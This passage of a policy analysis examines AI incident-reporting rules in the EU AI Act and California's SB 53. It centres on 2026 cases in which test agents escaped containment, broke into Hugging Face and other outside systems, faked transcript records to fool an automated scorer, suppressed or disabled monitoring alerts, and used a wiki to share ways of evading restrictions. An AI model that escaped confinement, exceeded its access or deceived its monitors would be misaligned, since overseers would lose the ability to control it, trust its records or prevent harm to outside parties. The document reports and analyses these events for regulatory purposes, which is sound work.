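The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Hennis puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

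### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a model internally for months before they release it, and some models never reach the public. It is uncertain whether the EU duty applies if an unreleased model causes a serious incident.

Several passages suggest that the duty also covers incidents that occur before a model goes on the market. Recital 115 of the Act calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Commitment 9 of the Code covers "the entire model lifecycle", which the Code's first recital says includes development before a model goes on the market. The Code also asks companies to consider the models they are developing or using, as well as those they sell, when they write their safety frameworks.

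The Act's binding articles, however, suggest that the duty begins only when a model goes on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before that point, and the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them, and a voluntary code cannot widen the Act. The Code's references to the whole lifecycle may therefore cover a model's early life only once the company has released it. On that reading, an accident during testing in March could become reportable only when the model goes on the market in June, too late to be of much use as a warning.

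Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for tests that a company deliberately conducts outside the laboratory. The phrase is therefore a poor fit for an agent that accidentally escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, even though that agent is acting in the real world.

A regulator could also argue that the internal model is a version of one already on the market. The Code treats variants with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards as versions of the same model, including the most advanced variants and those with few safeguards. This argument would work well for a released chatbot that the developer tests with its refusals switched off, but would be much weaker for a new model trained from scratch.

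Recital 97 gives a regulator some further support because it states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". For other models, it says the obligations should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer therefore could not easily rely on this exemption to keep its most capable models outside Article 55. It would have to rely on the exclusion for research and testing before release, which the recital does not remove.

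OpenAI's technical report attributes much of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to a highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the research model. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time, its part in the attack gives the AI Office a basis for applying the Act. If the research model had carried out the same attack alone, the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same, but OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

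The Commission is examining how far the Act reaches. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the requests to leading developers cover external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape. Lawyers cited by Constantin say the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

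### The public record of reports

The AI Office does not seem to have published any incident reports or a count of those it has received. The Code says that the Office will treat companies' submissions under the Act's confidentiality rules, so it is unlikely to publish the reports. The Office's presentation to the AI Act's Advisory Forum in November 2026 covered incidents, but Uuk's account of the meeting gives no figures.

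Most of what the public knows about these reports comes from journalists' questions. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's September 2026 article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident in May, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers had made that incident public and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that it could not confirm the researchers' claim, and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

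Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as an improvised message board. Hennis wrote on 8 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about it. Euractiv wrote ten days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Euractiv is probably right, since its article is more recent and it questioned the Commission directly. Hennis found the supposed report puzzling, because the takeover of a dormant wiki did not clearly cause any of the four harms.

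If Euractiv is right, OpenAI reported only the most serious of these three incidents. Euractiv infers that the company may be reading the duty narrowly, and notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The RubyGems case also depends on disputed facts. If the agents tried to exploit the flaw but failed, the Code would not require OpenAI to report the incident, because a near miss alone does not have to be reported. If they succeeded, the five-day deadline might have applied. The AI Office would have to investigate to find out, because a company that decides an event falls below the threshold does not have to send it the evidence. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, points out that even after a report, the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons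 with the rest of the industry.

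## California's SB 53 and the critical safety incident

California's reporting duty avoids the EU's uncertainty about models that a company uses only internally. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, whether or not the model is for sale. But a developer has to report only a *critical safety incident*, and most of that term's definition applies only after harm has happened (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

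### The four kinds of incident

An event is a critical safety incident if it fits any of four descriptions:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

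The first three descriptions require actual harm. For stolen weights and loss of control, somebody must die or be injured, but the injury need not be serious, so one broken wrist would be enough. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million worth of data without injuring anyone, the incident would not fit the third description, and the damage would be too small for the second. Stolen weights are also not reportable until somebody dies or is injured as a result. Under the broader reading of the EU's Code of Practice, a developer has five days to report a serious theft even if it has harmed nobody.

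The fourth description contains the law's only risk threshold. Suppose a developer uses a new model to write software, and the model disguises some of its commands so that the monitoring program does not flag them. The developer must report this deception only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. It probably does if the disguised commands started copies of the model on unmonitored servers, but probably does not if they only skipped a slow test. The law does not specify a baseline for the increase. A developer whose risk assessment already assumed that the model sometimes deceives its monitors could argue that another case does not increase the risk, so a pessimistic assessment could lead to fewer reports.

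The exception for evaluations is fairly narrow because it covers only tests designed to elicit the deception. A model that hid its actions from its developer during a test of its hacking skills could still trigger a report. Deceiving only a customer would not trigger a report.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a law firm's summary, omits the fourth description. A company that relied on the summary would miss the only case in which California requires a report before anybody is harmed.

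### Catastrophic risk

The second and fourth descriptions depend on the term *catastrophic risk*. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must amount to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to property damage above $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

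- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude some very damaging events. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step in a cyberattack that costs banks $3 billion, the attack does not fit the second item, because humans supervised the model throughout. If a model working alone defrauds 200,000 people of $10,000 each, the losses total $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 200,000 incidents rather than one.

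The law also excludes some sources of risk. It does not count information from a model if that information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer whose chatbot explained how to make a poison could therefore point to a chemistry textbook, and the dispute would be about how similar the two explanations were. The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which could rule out many military uses. A third exclusion, for harm involving a model and other software where the model did not materially contribute, adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution. The law does not treat a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

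SB 53 does not make clear how much harm must occur before a catastrophic risk "materializes". Suppose a man makes a nerve agent with a model's help, kills 20 people and seriously injures 25. On the natural reading, the catastrophic risk has not materialized, because that would take more than 50 casualties. The law's other descriptions of a critical safety incident probably don't fit either, because nobody stole the weights, the model did what its user asked, and it did not deceive its developer. A regulator could argue that the risk materialized when the man released the agent, and that any resulting harm counts. That reading would make the reporting duty much more useful, but it fits the law's wording less well.

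### Reporting to Cal OES

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. When the law passed, the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, counted five companies above both the revenue and computing thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

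A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The first description requires an injury, so the deadline can fall long after the developer discovers the underlying event. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and the developer notices on 10 March. On 20 August, somebody uses the stolen model in an attack that injures a guard, and the developer learns of the connection on 1 September. The report is due by 16 September, about six months after the developer noticed the theft.

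If a developer discovers that a critical safety incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for legislators, explains that the developer still has 15 days to report to Cal OES. But the 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If the developer learned in April that the thief was planning an attack, SB 53 would not require it to warn anyone, because nobody had been hurt yet. The committee's example is a developer that detects that its model helped develop a bioweapon. Unless somebody has already used the weapon, this does not seem to fit any of the four descriptions.

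The developer may, but need not, amend its short report if it learns more. Under the EU's Code, it would instead have to submit regular updates and a final report on the causes.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the same confidential portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. Every report must explain why the event qualifies, which an outsider may find hard because usually only the developer knows whether a model deceived it or someone stole the weights.

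Cal OES, the state's disaster agency, mostly deals with events such as wildfires and earthquakes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the agency lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour and needs specialised expertise to evaluate incidents. SB 53 also does not authorise it to demand a developer's logs. It can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) counts how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years. Michael Chen, one of the paper's co-authors, has since joined Cal OES.

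Cal OES may also accept a federal reporting rule in place of California's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. According to the San Francisco Public Press, OpenAI had asked the governor to accept compliance with international frameworks as well. A developer that chooses the federal route might not have to send California anything, so Cal OES could receive fewer reports even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

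From January 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and the legislature an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must omit information that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because there are so few large developers. Even the month of a theft might identify the company, so the first summaries may contain little more than incident counts.

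Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that cap is 0.2% of revenue, compared with the EU's maximum of 3%. The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about something they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation by their company. Failing to report an incident when the law requires it would count, so the attorney general might learn of an incident that the company had kept quiet.

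Large developers must separately send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The assessments cover risks from a model circumventing oversight, so a summary could mention an event below the incident threshold, such as a model disabling its monitoring during internal use and engineers stopping it before anyone was hurt. But the developer decides how much detail to include, and the law does not require the summary to list individual events.

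### How the harm requirement entered the law

California's first attempt at such a duty, SB 1047, applied a risk threshold to every type of incident. The bill, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. Four types of event counted if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of controls, and unauthorised use to cause or enable critical harm.

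Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest models and ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. He did not single out incident reporting. He then convened a group of experts, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener added an incident-reporting duty to SB 53, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the change as following the experts' recommendations.

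| | SB 1047 | SB 53 on 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | If the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | Always | If death or bodily injury results |
| Loss of control | No category of that name, but autonomous behaviour counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | If it causes death or bodily injury |
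| Deception of the developer | No separate category | If outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | As in July, but only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Recipient | Attorney general | Attorney general | Cal OES, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour notice |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection at first made the July bill stricter. Its July analysis contrasts the bill's 15-day deadline with the 72 hours in New York's bill and questions whether the attorney general could respond quickly to an imminent threat. Wiener agreed to the 24-hour deadline. He also accepted the annual summary, because otherwise only the attorney general would have seen the reports. Another amendment added a fifth kind of reportable incident, a model first reaching a danger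 threshold set by its developer. This would have given early warning because nothing had to go wrong first, but the final version left it out.

The committee also lowered the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener where the figure of 100 came from. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, later told the San Francisco Public Press, "We had to pick a number." The newspaper dates the reduction to September, but it already appears in the committee's marked-up text from July.

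Most of the weakening came on 5 September, a week before the Assembly's vote. The amendments added the injury requirement for stolen weights and narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The July version had included harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", which would have made it easier to add up the losses of 200,000 fraud victims. It had also included models that merely assist in a cyberattack, so it would have covered the gang's $3 billion attack on banks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in September that, "to address opposition concerns", lawmakers had restricted some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. It also warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the bill. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7.

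The public record does not show who asked for the injury requirement. In a joint letter quoted in the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had other complaints about reporting. They said that companies might not know all the facts within 15 days, that a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error, and that companies should have at least 60 days to correct violations. They also worried that criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain the internal-use summaries. The July version had required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, but lawmakers had already replaced this with confidential summaries. The groups did not get the 60-day correction period.

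Mebust said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Anthropic, which publicly supported the bill, gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had sought the late changes, Wiener said he could not recall the details and his office declined to answer. The newspaper also requested legislative records and received letters to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

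There was a reasonable case for narrowing the July wording, which, read literally, required a report whenever an employee opened a file of model weights without permission, even briefly. But SB 1047's risk test would have excluded such trivial events without delaying reports until someone was injured. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, told the newspaper that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called the theft of weights a "huge, huge red flag". Their case for reporting such thefts at once seems right.

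In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include expanding incident reporting (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The announcement followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms.

### Deciding whether control was lost

SB 53 does not define "loss of control", and experts and regulators use the term differently. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by about 100 experts, used it for hypothetical future scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The EU's Code of Practice describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection uses the term much more loosely, applying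 it to a program that its developers could simply have switched off. Under the heading "Loss of control", the committee's analysis describes how the program learned to drive a boat in circles in a video game because this earned more points than finishing the race.

The choice of definition can decide whether a company has to report. Suppose the hospital's record-merging agent runs on a frontier model and starts deleting files. An administrator tells it to stop, but it continues for 20 minutes until she revokes its password. A patient whose allergy record was deleted then gets the wrong drug and is injured. On the committee's loose usage, the hospital lost control when the agent began deleting files that nobody wanted deleted, so the model's developer must report the injury once it discovers what happened. Under the Safety Report's definition, nobody lost control, because revoking the password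 worked.

The answer is less certain under the Code's definition. The hospital arguably lost the ability to direct the agent when the agent ignored the order to stop. But if the agent had deleted the allergy record before that order, the loss of control did not cause the injury, and no report would be due. The developer would need the agent's logs to know when the deletion happened, and the hospital may hold them.

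The clause on loss of control also does not specify whose control must be lost, although the definition of catastrophic risk refers to control by the "developer or user". If an attacker hijacks an agent through instructions hidden on a web page, control passes from the user to the attacker. A developer could call this a security breach and argue that the third description does not apply.

A court would have some reason to prefer a broad definition. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally in line with its purposes, and its findings describe incident reports as a way to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". A broad definition could bring the hospital case within the law, but it could not remove the requirement of death or bodily injury. A model that escaped its developer's control and hurt nobody would still fall outside the third description.

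Until a court or the legislature settles the meaning, each developer has to choose its own interpretation. Reporting a doubtful case is a fairly small burden, because the report is short and confidential, and the company can explain why it doubts the event qualifies. But the report could make it harder for the company to defend a narrower definition later. If the company doesn't report, the attorney general must learn of the event from somebody else, then persuade a court that control was lost.

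Large developers could reduce the uncertainty by defining loss of control in the safety framework they must publish. The framework must describe, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents, and failing to comply with it can itself lead to a penalty. A developer that included a definition would therefore have to apply it even when it was inconvenient, rather than deciding after each incident what the term meant, as a vague framework would allow.

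## The 2026 containment failures that California's law did not capture

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. This was a *containment failure*, in which a model acts outside the environment meant to confine it. It was the first prominent test of SB 53's reporting duty, and a California official said it did not meet the law's threshold.

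### From the first warnings to disclosure

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards and meant to keep the agents off the internet. They got online on 8 July, looked on Hugging Face for material about the exercises, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the non-profit evaluator METR wrote with the safety group Redwood Research, counts about 700 agents in the attack.

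Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. It stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI began halting the exercises on 19 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in (OpenAI's technical report).

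OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI also reported the intrusion to the EU's AI Office.

OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May a team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server that supplies software packages. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and told the software's maker about the flaw. The tests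 resumed on 7 July.

A report to the state on 5 July would have come six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. But nobody had been hurt, so SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to send one.

Sources differ on how many models took part. Axios' headline, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), gives one, and KQED cites Bloomberg for three. OpenAI's first statement (2026) described "a combination of OpenAI models", including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Its later technical report puts the number at two. That report also describes another internal model that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, so the counts may partly depend on which events each source includes in the incident.

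The number of models involved does not matter under SB 53 as long as one of them was a frontier model. The research model that drove the attack probably qualifies, because OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The three descriptions that require harm

The first of SB 53's four descriptions of a critical safety incident concerns model weights and requires a death or bodily injury. On 19 July, the agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Even if they could have reached model weights from there, the incident would not fit the description without a death or injury.

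The second description, a catastrophic risk that materialises, fits the agents' conduct but not the damage they caused. The law lists cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, but the harm would normally have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but Hugging Face found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. The cleanup may have been expensive, but nothing suggests it cost close to $1 billion.

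A regulator could try the looser reading, under which the dangerous act alone is enough and any resulting harm counts. It would then have to show that this attack carried a foreseeable and material risk of a billion-dollar loss. That argument has some basis, because an attacker who controls a platform that distributes AI models might also reach the platform's users. But the agents were looking for ways to pass a test, so such a loss is harder to call foreseeable.

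The third description, loss of control, is the most natural one for agents that leave a test and attack another company. OpenAI's John Lindsay, who works on security, declined to classify the event when California legislators questioned him in August. He said the company considers, among other factors, whether a model is pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain its actions. The first factor would help OpenAI argue that it had not lost control, because many of the agents were still trying to pass their test, but the second would not, because agents kept getting past OpenAI's controls for eleven days before the company began stopping the tests.

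The third description also requires a death or bodily injury. If the agents had broken into a hospital and a patient had received the wrong dose as a result, OpenAI would probably have had to report the same containment failure.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The fourth description, deception of the developer, does not require anybody to be hurt. It excludes deception that occurs during an evaluation designed to elicit it, whereas ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The exclusion does not apply to the other descriptions, so the hospital injury would be reportable even though it began in a test. KQED and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, both overstate the exclusion. KQED states that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local describes the duty as limited to incidents outside an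 evaluation.

Another test that KQED describes comes closer to the exclusion. In April, a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system and send a message. If the model had deceived a monitoring program to get out, Anthropic could reasonably have said that the test invited the deception. But Mythos then went further and built a route to the wider internet, and any deception in that step would be harder to excuse.

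OpenAI would seem to have only a weak argument that its evaluation invited the behaviour too. The evaluation did prompt the models to pursue complex attacks with reduced safeguards, but the agents' task was to attack assigned programs, not the systems that confined them, and OpenAI calls what they did unintended.

The exclusion therefore probably does not settle the matter, which depends on whether the agents' conduct fits the rest of the description. The best evidence that it does comes from METR's report. Agents developed a way to make the record of their actions show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained such fakes. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Falsifying a record in the expectation that the developer's software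 will check it looks much like deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. Arguably, agents that can attack another company for days are also more dangerous if they can falsify the evidence.

There is also a good case that the law did not cover the agents' deception. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary published under the same title that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The fakes that the investigators saw were small tests that anyone could easily notice. Agents altered some logs, but not the ones the transcripts came from. The scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer, and OpenAI's usual monitoring of models' reasoning was not running on these tests, so the agents had less monitoring to subvert than they assumed. Most importantly, the law requires the deception itself to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic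 risk, and most of the danger here came from the hacking.

The argument against a duty to report seems slightly stronger on the published evidence, mainly because of that last point. But the question is close enough that a cautious company would have reported.

A later discovery may fit the description better. OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If they did so covertly during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and the dispute would be over how much this increased catastrophic risk. The public cannot check whether OpenAI told Cal OES, because SB 53 keeps the reports confidential.

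### The state's position

Two committees of the California Assembly held a joint hearing on 10 August, and CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) provides a transcript. Jonathan Snow, who heads the homeland security division at Cal OES, testified that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He said the state knew of the recent incidents through voluntary public disclosure, and that his office had afterwards briefed frontier developers on their reporting obligations.

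Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether any reports had arrived through the state's portal. Snow replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents but did not give a number.

Snow's conclusion may be right, but the exchange explains little about how Cal OES reached it. Bauer-Kahan had said that loss of control requires a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. That is roughly the test for catastrophic risk, whereas one injury is enough for loss of control. She also listed a spending threshold among the conditions, although the duty to report applies to frontier developers of any size. Snow did not correct her on either point, and neither of them mentioned deception.

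Probably nobody outside OpenAI could have assessed the deception question by then. If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. METR and Redwood Research published their evidence of falsified transcripts on 26 August, sixteen days after Snow testified. OpenAI could argue for a later deadline if it learned of the falsification only after the investigators arrived on 29 July.

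Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear "to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," and she called this the primary problem. She added that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Although Mission Local took her to mean how dangerous an incident must be, she seems to have meant the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. If so, her claim conflicts with the San Francisco Public Press's count of five companies above the computing and revenue thresholds. An empty portal could mean that nothing reportable had happened or that companies were not reporting, and Cal OES would need other information to tell which.

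A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That limit is reasonable for crimes such as the theft of a company's payroll data, which reveals little about the safety of its models. In the Hugging Face incident, however, the company's own models carried out the attack, and the statement gave no reason for the law to exclude such a case.

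Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. This is plausible because the bill's test was increased risk rather than actual harm, though OpenAI could have disputed that the incident increased risk.

### What companies disclosed voluntarily

Bauer-Kahan told Snow that the companies' voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would yield. They clearly contained more material than California's short form. OpenAI published a detailed technical report and gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning.

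But OpenAI also decided what the outside investigators could examine. It limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the warning signs in May and the attack on its own systems on 19 July. Three investigators spent a total of six days on its premises and answered seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended and how OpenAI had investigated and responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to the conclusions was lost except where the text notes it.

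METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits that it valued at roughly $400,000. The investigators also knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings. An authority with the power to demand records would not depend on companies to invite it.

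A regulator would want to know why the tests continued after the warnings, but the investigators had agreed not to examine the company's response. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew, and when, was still an open question. OpenAI's own reports give some of the dates. According to them, leaders who handled the July alert did not understand what the agents' messages meant, but no independent party has confirmed this.

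OpenAI's disclosure led at least one competitor, Anthropic, to look for similar cases. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three in which models had entered the systems of real organisations. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the August hearing that an outside evaluator had left internet access open by mistake, although the test instructions stated that the model had none. The organisations' names were very similar to those used as examples in the test. Guru stressed that the model had not broken out of a sandbox, the isolated environment used for such tests.

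Anthropic had apparently overlooked these three cases until it searched for them, so a duty to report within 15 days of discovery would not have revealed them any sooner. Unusually, the company also said how many logs it had searched, which gives a rate of one case per 47,000 logs. According to Guru, one of the models involved was not a frontier model. If she was using the law's computing threshold, SB 53 would not require a report about that model even if somebody had died.

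In its July coverage of the Hugging Face attack, KQED named OpenAI and Anthropic as the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. By 10 August, Snow had also named Meta as a company whose systems had gained unauthorised access to real businesses. Mission Local says SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents either.

The public learned about the German wiki from Reuters on 4 September, when Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that independent researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the site, which is for programmers. The activity began in May. When a moderator started deleting the agents' pages in June, the agents made backups. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but did not disclose the activity while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach,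 according to two people familiar with the matter.

OpenAI replied that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, so it would not have belonged in a report on that incident. Four people told Reuters that some investigators at the company had wanted a wider investigation but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The next day it confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, and said the industry lacked "a clear standard for how to report misalignment", meaning unintended behaviour by AI systems (Satter).

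SB 53's fourth description of a reportable incident requires both deception and increased catastrophic risk, and the wiki case probably does not meet it either. The agents shared ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing, which is arguably better evidence of deception than the faked transcripts, but cheating on tests through a programmers' wiki is weak evidence of increased catastrophic risk. At Hugging Face, the danger was clearer than the deception. OpenAI therefore had an argument against reporting in each case.

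### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, after an investigation in which he subpoenaed the company. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in tests more than 80 times but had made only 27 of these incidents public. Even if these figures are right, OpenAI may not have broken SB 53, because the law requires a report of losing control of an agent in a test only if the incident injures somebody or meets another of the law's criteria.

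The suit alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about safety and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He wants the court to order changes to the company's practices, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the unfair competition law. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

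None of these three news accounts mentions a claim that OpenAI failed to report an incident under SB 53. Bonta enforces SB 53 and could have sought its penalties too. He might also have cited a missed report under the unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. The apparent absence of such a claim is consistent with Cal OES's view that no report was due. But Bonta may also have preferred to sue over OpenAI's public statements about safety rather than argue over what SB 53 means.

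## New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

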